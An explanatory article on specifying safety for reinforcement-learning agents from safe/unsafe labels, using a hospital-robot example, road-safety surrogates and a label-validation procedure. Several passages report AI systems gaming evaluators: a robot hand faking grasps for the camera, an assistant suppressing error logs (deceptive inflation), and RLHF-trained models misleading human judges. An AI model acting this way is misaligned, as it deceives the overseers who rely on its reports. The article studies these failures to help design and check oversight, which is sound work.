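# Specifying Safety for Learned Agents When the Hazard Is Unknown or Known Only Through Labels

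## Safety costs, hazards and labels

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An *agent*, which may be a robot, a piece of control software or a program that produces text, acts repeatedly in an environment, and a training algorithm adjusts it to earn a higher score. Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that the agent avoid some harm while earning its score. Most safe reinforcement learning methods assume that someone can put a number on how unsafe each possible action is, but often nobody can. Designers then have only recorded behaviour that people or programs have labelled safe or unsafe, and must use these labels to produce an agent that avoids the harm.

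A hypothetical hospital robot that carries medicines and linen between wards illustrates the basic terms. Its *state* at each moment consists of its position, its speed, its sensor readings and what is on its tray. It takes an *action*, such as turning or braking, and enters a new state. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a *trajectory*, and any stretch of it is a *segment*. The *policy* is the rule that picks the actions, usually a trained neural network. Policies and surroundings both involve some chance, so the same policy produces different trajectories on different days. The *reward* is a number given at each step that measures progress on the task, here perhaps a bonus for each parcel delivered and a small deduction for each minute spent.

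### The constrained decision problem

Nothing in that reward keeps the robot from clipping a patient's drip stand if doing so saves a few seconds. The designers could deduct points for collisions, but then they have to decide how many deliveries one collision is worth, and a policy that delivers enough can afford to hit people. The standard alternative keeps two accounts. In a *constrained Markov decision process* every step carries, besides its reward, a *cost*, which is a number that counts towards a safety limit. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before.) Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, write the problem in its usual form:

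$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy. $J_R(\pi)$ is the total reward $R(s_0,a_0)+\dots+R(s_T,a_T)$, averaged over all runs the policy might produce, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. $J_C(\pi)$ is the average total cost, with each step's cost $C(s_t,a_t)$ in place of its reward. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose average total cost per run is at most $d$, the *budget*. Many papers also apply a discount factor so that later steps count for less.

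*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the simple example of an electric car. The cost is the energy the car uses, and the limit is the energy in its battery, which must last until the next charging station. Both numbers are shown on the dashboard.

Low and Kumar object to two assumptions in the formula. The first is that cost depends only on the current state and action. This fails when the danger depends on the history. If the state records only position and speed, a robot rolling down an ordinary corridor is in the same state whether or not it has just left an isolation ward. A designer could add the visit to the state description, but would do so only if they already knew that it mattered. The second assumption is that a simulator supplies a numerical cost at every step. Outside a simulator, few harms can be scored this way.

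The budget may also be unknown. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) treat the budget $d$ as a known limit on acceptable risk and learn only the cost $C$. In *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025), both are unknown. A budget is meaningful only in the units of its cost, and the scale of a learned cost depends on the fitting procedure. Chirra and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting each step's cost to 0 or 1, so that, discounting aside, the budget limits the number of unsafe steps.

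A constraint on average total cost guarantees less safety than a newcomer might expect. Suppose that each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1. One policy spends one step in an unsafe state on every run. Another spends a hundred steps in unsafe states on one run in a hundred and is safe on the rest. Both have an average total cost of exactly 1, so a limit on the average can't distinguish them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint "soft" when the budget is above the lowest attainable cost. Such a constraint permits visits to states whose cost is far above the budget if those visits are rare enough.

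Some constraints are stricter than a limit on expected cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common formulations, some of which require the limit to hold with probability one, usually at some loss of reward. Another form limits the probability that a run ever becomes unsafe. Every unsafe run contains at least one unsafe step, so the share of unsafe runs cannot exceed the average number of unsafe steps per run. An average budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per run therefore guarantees that at most one run in a hundred is unsafe. It also rules out a policy whose one unsafe run in a hundred contains several unsafe steps, although that policy would meet a one-per-cent limit on unsafe runs. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the two kinds of limit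 are not equivalent. They extend a training method to cover limits on the probability of a collision, and test it on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Limits on expected cost remain common, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so the same algorithms can handle both.

### Hazards that people recognise and hazards that nobody has imagined

The *hazard* is the harm the designers want to avoid, whether or not anyone has described or observed it. A hazard can lack a cost for two different reasons.

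People may recognise a hazard on sight but be unable to write a formula for it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot arm pick up an open bag of sweets. Anyone can tell from a photograph that the sweets have spilled, but defining a spill in terms of joint angles and coordinates is nearly impossible, so the researchers trained a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe. For self-driving cars, Chirra and colleagues give the examples of aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking. A formula for these would have to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and people would still disagree about what counts as aggressive. People also disagree about how fast a drone may fly near a person. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human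 Feedback using Conformal Prediction* to show that safety can depend partly on personal preference.

The hazard may also be one that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448, a standard used by car engineers, covers this case. It deals with automated vehicles that cause harm although no component has broken, for instance because a sensor works poorly in some kind of weather. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and asks manufacturers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Engineers can write a test for an unknown scenario only after someone discovers it.

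Safety labels work very well for the spilled sweets. They help less with hazards that no designer imagined, but a person who watches enough runs may flag one. Low and Kumar consider it an advantage of a separate safety model that designers can retrain it as new unsafe patterns are discovered. Either way, the harmful behaviour must occur in a labelled run, and the labeller must be able to see it.

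### From hazard to behaviour

Between the hazard and what the agent finally does there is a chain:

hazard → what the labeller observes → label → learned cost → behaviour

Error can enter at every step. Suppose the hospital's safety team labels the robot's runs using recordings from corridor cameras. The *labeller*, who could be a person or a program, watches each recording and gives it a *safety label*, a judgement that the behaviour was safe or unsafe. The recordings show collisions with people and trolleys, but not contamination. If the robot's wheels carry bacteria from an isolation ward to the ward next door, the recording shows an uneventful delivery, and even a careful labeller will mark it safe. The team's labels are therefore *proxy labels*, which record something correlated with harm to patients (collisions) instead of the harm itself.

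The next step, from observation to label, varies between people. Feldman and colleagues let an observer end a run as soon as it turns unsafe, so the data depend on how cautious that observer is. Some people will stop a robot when a collision only looks imminent. Chirra and colleagues cite earlier findings that people give less consistent feedback in numbers than in yes-or-no form. They also fix the labeling rule in advance, so that a segment is unsafe if any state in it is unsafe.

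A *learned cost* is a model that designers fit to the labels and use in place of the unknown true cost. One difficulty is *credit assignment*, which means finding out which steps of a trajectory caused its label. With the bag of sweets, a spill becomes inevitable once the arm has yanked the bottom of the bag upwards, before any camera shows a sweet on the table. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) points out a less obvious difficulty: a learned cost can rank every run correctly, and correctly classify each as safe or unsafe, but still underestimate the average cost. True costs often have a long tail because one collision tends to lead to others, and a model that gets only the order right may flatten that tail, making a policy that is over budget appear to be within it.

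The last step, from learned cost to behaviour, can go wrong even when the signal is accurate. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. A training method that only minimised stops produced a lander that avoided every stop by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

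A reward for finishing the task prevents that kind of idleness, but it is also dangerous because training will favour any route whose learned cost is too low. In the hospital, a cost fitted to collision labels does not penalise a short cut through the isolation ward. If the short cut saves time, a robot trained on these labels may well carry more contamination than one not trained for speed.

How well the learned cost reproduces the labels and how well the labels track the harm are separate questions, and experiments with simulated labels bear only on the first. In Low and Kumar's experiments with their TraCeS method, a script supplies the labels by applying the true safety rule. The TraCeS agent comes close to an *oracle baseline*, an agent trained with the true cost. This is good evidence about fitting and training, but not about how well labels track harm, because the script made them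 match by construction. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) also generates its feedback from a known reward, then adds noise. Random noise is a fair stand-in for a distracted reviewer, but not for a camera that points the wrong way, because the camera's errors all fall on the same hazard.

### The forms that feedback takes

A safe/unsafe mark on a whole run is only one of the things that designers can ask for.

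- A label per step shows exactly which state and action was unsafe. Low and Kumar describe this kind of data as potentially "prohibitively expensive" to collect.
- A label per segment shows that something within a short stretch was unsafe. Shorter segments narrow down the culprit and, as Chirra and colleagues note, cost more to label.
- A label per whole run shows only whether the run was acceptable, and leaves all the credit assignment to the model.
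- A stop signal marks the moment at which a person judged that the behaviour should not continue. Pronovost and colleagues add that it gives no indication of what the agent should have done instead.
- A comparison shows which of two runs was safer. Metz and colleagues report the common assumption that people find this easier than giving absolute scores. It fixes the order of costs and leaves their level open, since adding the same amount to the cost of every run changes no comparison, and both runs may have been dreadful. For this reason Li and colleagues collect safe/unsafe labels as well.
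- A safe demonstration shows one way of doing the task within the limits, and the designers infer what is forbidden from what the expert avoided. According to Liu and colleagues, various combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstration, so methods usually assume that the reward is known.

The obvious way to choose among these forms of feedback is by how hard they are to collect. Demonstrations do badly on this measure because they require an expert who can operate the machine, and Low and Kumar argue that recognising an unsafe pattern is easier than showing how to do the job properly. But the form of feedback can also change which hazards get into the data. A nurse who steers the hospital robot by remote control knows about infection and would take it round the isolation ward. The detour records knowledge that a reviewer could not have got from the corridor footage,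 though it is unclear whether a model would learn it as a prohibition or as a harmless habit.

### Misses, false alarms, coverage and shift

A *miss* (false negative) is an unsafe case that the learned cost or the labeller marks as safe. A *false alarm* (false positive) is a safe case marked as unsafe. Either is easy to eliminate by allowing more of the other. For example, a monitor that flags every case has no misses, but it raises a false alarm on every safe case. In a hospital, a false alarm delays a parcel, whereas a miss may injure someone, so a designer will normally accept many false alarms to prevent one miss.

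Any miss rate depends on who decided which cases were unsafe. Feldman and colleagues build a warning system with a statistical guarantee that, on average, it fails to alert in at most a chosen fraction of unsafe runs. When a person does the labelling, "unsafe" in practice means that the person stopped the run. The hospital's camera reviewers stopped none of the contaminated deliveries, so a warning system that used their labels could meet its guarantee while missing every contaminated delivery.

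*Coverage* is the range of situations and kinds of harm that the labelled data represent. A large dataset can have poor coverage, for example if it consists of ten thousand daytime runs along one corridor. Nakamura and colleagues use a model learned from recordings to predict the results of the arm's movements. They note that even a perfect solution would give an assurance only with respect to the data used to train that model and the failure classifier.

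*Distribution shift* is a change between the labelled situations and those the agent later meets. For example, a hospital may rebuild a wing or start sending the robot out at night. Feldman and colleagues recommend collecting labelled runs from starting states that match the expected conditions of use, which helps with foreseeable changes. Training also causes shift, because the policy enters states that earlier runs never reached as it improves. Chirra and colleagues expect the learned cost to be least reliable in those states, so they go back to the labeller whenever a run contains enough unfamiliar states.

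For the hospital, fresh labels of that kind would address the rebuilt wing and the night shifts, but they would not help with contamination if they came from the same cameras. Another year of footage would add data from more corridors, hours and crowds, but it would also add many contaminated runs labeled safe.

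## Choosing labels that track the hazard

The best time to prevent misses like the hospital's contaminated deliveries is before labelling starts, when designers decide what labellers can examine and what counts as unsafe.

### Labellers who cannot see the harm

In the best-known case, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping objects. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system, developed with DeepMind, in which a person watches two short clips of an agent and picks the better one. A program fits a reward to these choices, and the agent trains on that reward. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour. On the grasping task, the robot hand placed its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping from the camera's position, so the evaluators approved. The researchers corrected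 this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

During training, the hand tries many movements, and the ones that earn approval are reinforced. Hovering in front of an object is easier than picking it up, so the hand could learn to fool people without planning to.

A labeller's judgement can depend only on the information that reaches them. If two runs produce the same recording, no way of judging recordings can separate them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what this implies for *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the general name for training an agent on human judgements of its behaviour. In their model, an evaluator sees an observation $O(\vec s)$ of a run $\vec s$ and forms a belief $B$ about which runs could have produced it. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so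 it learns the wrong quantity:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s\,'} B\big(\vec s\,'\mid O(\vec s)\big)\,G(\vec s\,')$$

Here $G$ is the true value of a run, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is how good the run looks.

Their main theorem has several conditions. A given run must always produce the same observation. The evaluator must choose between runs at random according to a standard formula, under which a run wins more often the better it looks. The learning program must have unlimited comparisons, and training must find the policy that looks best. Suppose that this policy is not truly best, and that the truly best policy does not look best. The theorem then guarantees that the trained policy has at least one of two faults:

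- *Deceptive inflation* means that the policy looks better than the truly best one, and that evaluators overestimate it by more.
- *Overjustification* means that evaluators underestimate the policy by less than they underestimate the truly best one, but the policy is worse. It has spent too much on making its good work visible.

Lang and colleagues illustrate both faults with an assistant that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and suppressed the error. With a trusting evaluator, the assistant's best strategy is to hide errors. A suspicious evaluator can also lead the assistant to act badly. When a simulated evaluator put a 90% probability on a hidden failure, the assistant attempted an installation,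 with errors visible, that it should have skipped.

In the hospital, it would not help for reviewers to suspect that some uneventful recordings hide contamination. Suppose a contaminated delivery does 5 units of harm and the short cut through the isolation ward saves time worth 1 unit. Reviewers will take 0.5 off the value of every uneventful recording if they think one in ten hides contamination, or 2.5 if they think half do. Because the deduction is the same for clean and contaminated runs, the short cut still looks better by 1 unit when it is actually worse by 4.

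The theorem is about comparisons and describes the limit of perfect training, so it doesn't estimate how badly a particular agent will behave. The point about identical recordings applies unchanged to safe/unsafe labels.

One proposed remedy is to model what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best action in all four. The version that modeled these beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the remaining test because a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average value for the two cases.

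Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a labeller's belief by a few features of the run. This is more realistic than assuming a probability for every possible sequence of states, which nobody holds. If the labeller approved because they believed the hand had grasped the ball, the learning program should credit grasping, not hovering. The paper shows that feedback is enough to determine the value of any run when the combinations of features that labellers believe they have seen span, in the sense of linear algebra, all the combinations that can occur.

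In the hospital example, each run can be written as a pair (collision, contamination). The camera reviewers believe they have seen (0,0) or (1,0), and no weighted sum of these gives (0,1), so by this condition their feedback contains no information about how bad contamination is. If the hospital swabs the wheels after some runs and shows reviewers the results, (0,1) enters the data. The condition is a theoretical result, and it assumes that designers know what the labellers believe and can compute the true features of each run.

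Designers can detect this problem without a model of the labeller's beliefs. They can show the same labeller some runs twice, first as usual and later with an extra camera angle or sensor reading. If the labels change, the usual view left out something that matters to the label. For each hazard they know of, designers can also identify what evidence would reveal it and check that the labeller receives that evidence.

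### Labellers whom the output persuades

A labeller may have all the evidence and still accept a bad output because it is convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs. The researchers trained the models against automatic scorers meant to imitate human judgement, then had people judge outputs from before and after training.

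Thirty-five people judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the chance to run their own tests. None of the judges knew which model had produced an output, and they were paid more for correct judgements. The researchers used two scorers for question answering, one fitted to judgements of similar arguments and one fitted to general chatbot preferences.

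| Task and scorer | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific scorer | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general scorer | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column gives the evaluators' misses on items that both versions of the model got wrong. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the rise in misses. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

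Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to these figures in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They inspected the code and found that the question-answering scorers never received the passage, so the scorers could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model in training received only a short extract, which in roughly 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. Chandna and colleagues reran the general-scorer experiment with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they restored the missing-information faults but kept the newer model, it learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. They did not repeat the human study.

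Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that real evaluators have no time to check long articles either. The second point is fair, but a designer who knows that the scorer can't check answers should expect trouble. The experiment is good evidence that training against a scorer with no access to the facts can produce outputs that mislead people who have access but little time, but weak evidence that RLHF does this when the scorer and the model have the information they need. Wen and colleagues' own control fits this reading, since a model trained on true correctness improved at the task and misled people far less often. The programming result is more robust. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, but the critics say they would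 be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, vague wording, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language also became more common.

Designers can keep a set of items with known correct answers to check whether persuasive outputs are misleading labellers. If approval rises between training rounds while correctness stays flat, the labels have started to track persuasiveness. A developer who only reads a few outputs may miss this, because those outputs can persuade the developer too. Checking outcomes helps more than warning labellers to be careful. People who label programs should have a strong set of tests, and the hospital's reviewers should see where the robot's wheels went before they read any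 summary its software wrote. Any program that learns from the labels needs the same evidence.

### Recorded events that stand in for the harm

Serious accidents are rare, so engineers often count more common events instead, such as near misses. Road safety research has tested these substitutes for decades, and its results are a good guide to how a proxy label can fail.

*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) uses data from the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary driving with video and motion sensors. An event counted as a near-crash if someone had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre, close to the vehicle's limits, to avoid a crash. Near-crashes occur roughly 10 to 15 times as often as crashes. Guo and colleagues propose that a substitute event should have the same or similar causes as the harm, and that the frequencies of the two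 should rise and fall together across different settings.

Some of their evidence is encouraging. Each additional near-crash on a driver's record was associated with 23% more crashes. Counts of crashes and near-crashes were also almost perfectly correlated across weather conditions, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 (an $R^2$ of 1 means that one count predicts the other exactly). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because most driving probably takes place in ordinary weather, so both counts would be highest there even if their causes were unrelated.

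Sorting the same events by what happened in them gives a different result. According to slides from UGPTI (2015), a transport research institute, the $R^2$ was 0.19 across types of conflict and only 0.03 across the factors that triggered the events. Single-vehicle events made up 54% of crashes but 8% of near-crashes. Guo and colleagues found that drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes and 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers reacted in all 377 near-crashes but only 5 of 14 crashes.

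Much of this follows from the definition of a near-crash, which requires an evasive manoeuvre. A driver who falls asleep and leaves the road can therefore have a crash without a near-crash. Guo and colleagues don't think this rules out using near-crashes, because they want to estimate how dangerous things like drowsiness are, and a driver's reaction is not a risk factor in that sense. They also found that adding near-crashes to the data always lowered the estimated risk, so an estimate from the combined data can serve as a lower bound. Their defence does not apply well to a learned agent, because its failure to react may be exactly what the designers need to penalise.

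Other studies differ on whether near-crashes can substitute for crashes. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (2014) applied the statistics of extreme events to the 100-Car data and found a severe discrepancy involving rear-end near-crashes. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* supports near-crashes as a practical alternative for events of high and moderate severity.

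Hard braking is even easier to record, because a phone or car can detect it without anyone watching a video. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking in cars using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 stretches of road in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Eighteen times as many stretches had recorded hard braking as had crashes. Stretches with more hard braking had more crashes after allowing for road type, ramps and other features, and this association was statistically significant in both states.

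The effect was much larger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. With so many stretches of road, even a very weak relationship can be statistically significant. A designer who tested hard braking in Virginia and then used it as a label in California would trust it far too much.

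Li, Shahane and colleagues also point out that their braking data come from a recent month and their crash data from earlier years, so the comparison can only reveal causes that stay fairly stable, such as road layout. Using the label to train a driver raises another problem. The study shows that places with more braking have more crashes, but not that a car will crash less if it learns to brake less. A car that learned to brake too late would improve its braking record.

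Suppose the hospital counts each emergency stop as an unsafe event. The robot stops only for things its sensors detect. If they can't detect glass doors, the robot will hit the doors without stopping, and those runs will be labeled safe. Designers can find such gaps by counting, for each kind of obstacle, how many recorded collisions followed a stop, since an overall correlation between stops and collisions would hide the failure to detect glass doors.

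Designers can often do better by choosing an event that doesn't depend on the agent's own reaction, such as the smallest distance between robot and person measured by a ceiling sensor. They can also narrow the event. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes a comparison at eight junctions with traffic lights in which hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes. The place where a driver brakes may therefore be a better sign of danger than braking alone.

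### States that leave out what makes an act unsafe

Sometimes the labeller can see a hazard that the agent cannot. Suppose a reviewer correctly marks the hospital robot's turns as unsafe whenever the floor is wet, which happens one day in twenty. The robot's state includes its position and speed but nothing about the floor. The learned cost function therefore receives identical inputs with different labels, and can at best estimate a 5% chance that a turn is unsafe. A rule that raises an alarm above 50% would pass every turn, so it would be right 95% of the time but miss every unsafe case. More labels would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

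Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied such gaps in 2018 and called them *blind spots*. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein traced unwanted side effects to incomplete models of this kind. Designers tend to include what the task requires, so a delivery robot's state will contain doors and obstacles but perhaps not whether a patient is asleep.

Conflicting labels can also come from careless labelling, which a repeat test can distinguish from missing information in the state. If the same reviewer looks again at two matching turns and still calls one safe and the other unsafe, the recordings probably differ in something the state leaves out. Asking the reviewer for a reason is the quickest way to find it.

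The direct remedy is to add the missing feature, perhaps with a floor sensor or the cleaning schedule. If earlier parts of the run contain clues, such as a wheel that slipped a few metres back, a cost function that depends on history can use them. The policy needs those clues too. When Low and Kumar gave their policy only the current state, without the summary of history that their safety model used, it could not fully comply with the constraint. If neither the sensors nor the history indicate whether a floor is wet, the robot has to treat all floors as possibly wet.

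### Harm that arrives late or accumulates

A reviewer who labels a delivery the same evening can't know whether a patient will develop an infection next week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent risk for an AI health assistant, which may learn to give answers that comfort patients at the time instead of answers that help them over the long term. The label accurately records the patient's reaction, but it was given before the outcome.

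Harm can also come from many acts that are each acceptable. A robot passing a ward once at night makes a little noise, and no sensible reviewer would stop it, but sixty passes could keep the whole ward awake. Chirra and colleagues label a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe, which can't capture this harm when every state is acceptable on its own. Low and Kumar call a run safe only if every segment of it is safe, and they count the full run as a segment. Their definition can represent harm that builds up over a run if the labeller judges the run as a whole, but not if each of the sixty passes is a separate run.

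The symptom of both problems is that the labels look steady while some slower record, such as infection rates or patients' complaints about sleep, gets worse. Hospitals often keep such records for other reasons, so a designer can easily compare them with the labels.

All the remedies require more time or data. Designers can leave a label open until the outcome is known, or they can label a longer unit, such as a week on one ward. With weekly labels, twenty wards yield about a thousand labels a year, and each label also reflects staffing, visitors and the season. If the designers know which exposure accumulates, they can measure it and include the running total in the agent's state. Each of sixty passes a night then adds a small amount to a total that has a nightly limit, and no reviewer has to judge whether a single pass was acceptable.

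### Labellers who disagree

Two people may label the same run differently because one made a mistake, because they understand "unsafe" differently, or because they agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A majority vote treats all three cases alike.

Even one person's ratings can vary a great deal. Ghafouri and colleagues examined pairs of very similar items rated by the same person in two datasets of human ratings of AI conversations and requests. They counted a difference of 15 points or more on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request to an AI is, 240 of 673 were. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a reworded version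 at 0.

In PluriHarms, such errors leaned in one direction, so they would not tend to cancel out over many raters as random errors would. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Age, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so designers can't screen for it in advance.

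The PluriHarms comparison rests on only seven pairs of requests, and the requests in some pairs differed in meaning. The scale may also explain part of the link, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters leads to better-trained models. Consistency also doesn't guarantee validity, since the hospital's reviewers could each label every contaminated run the same way each time and still be wrong.

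Ghafouri and colleagues note that reward models usually learn the majority label, and that developers often drop or down-weight items with high disagreement. For safety labels, this can remove the most useful information. Suppose a subtle hazard is visible in a recording, but each labeller has only a 30% chance of noticing it, independently of the others. A majority of five labellers will flag it about 16% of the time, which is worse than a single labeller, while at least one of the five will flag it 83% of the time. However, treating every flag as decisive increases false alarms. If each labeller wrongly flags 5% of safe runs, again independently, at least one of the five will flag 23% of them. A sensible compromise is to send any run with at least one flag to a specialist, and to store the individual labels along with the final one.

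Repeating a few items for each labeller is an easy way to measure inconsistency, but it won't show whether two people are consistently applying different meanings of "unsafe". Designers need labellers' reasons to detect that. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, asked people to compare clips of a simulated racing car and say whether safety was the reason for their choice. A preference based on safety might count as 1 and an ordinary preference as 0.75, so the learned reward responds more strongly to safety. In tests with real users, using these justifications could improve the aspect of safety that people named, but sometimes worsened performance or other aspects of safety.

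The reasons labellers give can also show how to handle a disagreement. If a nurse flags a run because the robot came out of an isolation ward, and four technicians pass it because the robot hit nothing, they are applying different definitions. The designers should rewrite the instructions, and may want separate labels for collision and contamination. If everyone agrees that the robot passed 40 centimetres from a patient but they disagree about whether that is acceptable, more evidence won't settle the question, and someone responsible for the ward has to choose the limit.

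### Testing labels on a small sample

Before paying for thousands of labels, designers can compare a few hundred with a more direct and expensive measure of the harm. In the hospital, this might be a laboratory test of swabs from the robot's wheels. A swab is still a proxy for infection, but a much closer one than camera footage.

1. **Fix the direct measure first.** Write down the harm, the measure and the result that will count as harmful before looking at any labels. For delayed harm, allow enough time for the outcome to appear.
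2. **Sample runs labelled safe as well as runs labelled unsafe.** The labeller's misses are all among the runs labelled safe. Include the conditions in which the label seems most likely to fail, and record what fraction of each group the sample contains.
3. **Keep the two measurements separate.** The laboratory should not know the labels. Have the original labellers repeat some of their items, and show them others with fuller evidence.
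4. **Estimate the share of harmful runs that the labels catch.** Overall agreement can be very misleading. Suppose that reviewers mark 950 of 1,000 runs safe and 50 unsafe. Swabs of all 50 unsafe runs find 5 contaminated, and swabs of a random 100 of the safe runs find 8. That implies about 76 contaminated runs among the 950. Labels and swabs agree on about 88% of runs, yet the labels catch only 5 of an estimated 81 contaminated ones, or 6%. Sampling error could move that figure to about 13%, which would still be useless.
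5. **Break the result down.** Guo and colleagues' requirement that a substitute should track the harm across different settings applies here. Calculate the catch rate for each ward, time of day and kind of harm for which there are enough cases.
6. **Find out why each miss happened.** The missing evidence may have been outside the recording, or the labeller may have had it and overlooked it. Change the view, the instructions or the event accordingly, and test again on new runs.
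7. **Repeat the test on a trial agent trained with the labels.** Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved 30% of wrong programs before training and 48% afterwards. A check on the first agent's behaviour would have given only the lower figure.

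## Collecting unsafe examples without causing the harm

Learning a cost function requires examples of both safe and unsafe behaviour. Unsafe examples are hard to collect because a careful agent rarely produces them, and letting a careless agent produce them causes damage. If one step in 100,000 is unsafe, a team that labels a million random steps will find about ten unsafe ones.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gradually learns to avoid accidents by having them and being penalized. The alternatives differ in how much harm they risk and how much human work they require.

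| Way of getting unsafe examples | Harm during collection | Main human work |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent act, then label the results | Every unsafe example is a real accident | Labelling runs |
| Have a person block unsafe actions | Whatever the person misses or stops too late | Watching every step |
| Label behaviour that a learned simulator imagines | Accidents while recording data for the simulator | Recording that data, then labelling clips |
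| Ask about doubtful actions before the agent takes them | None, if the method's assumptions hold | Fewer labels, on doubtful cases only |
| Use old logs and incident records | No new harm | Finding, matching and labelling recordings |

### Blocking dangerous actions by hand

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put a person between the agent and its environment. At each step, the person sees the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. Each decision labels one state and action as safe or catastrophic. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these labels to imitate the person, then permanently takes over the blocking.

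The researchers tried this on three Atari video games. Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so they picked events to treat as catastrophes:

- in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen;
- in Space Invaders, shooting the player's own defensive barriers;
- in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level.

A person can prevent all of these at the last moment, so the overseer only has to recognize imminent danger and doesn't need to be good at the game. Many other accidents can't be prevented that late. When a Pong player loses a point, for example, the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier.

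Two of the researchers acted as overseers, watching every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours and blocking catastrophic actions. They then trained the Blocker and set its output threshold to keep misses as close to zero as possible, accepting more false alarms. The game went back to full speed, and the Blocker supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours.

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the human overseer and then the Blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

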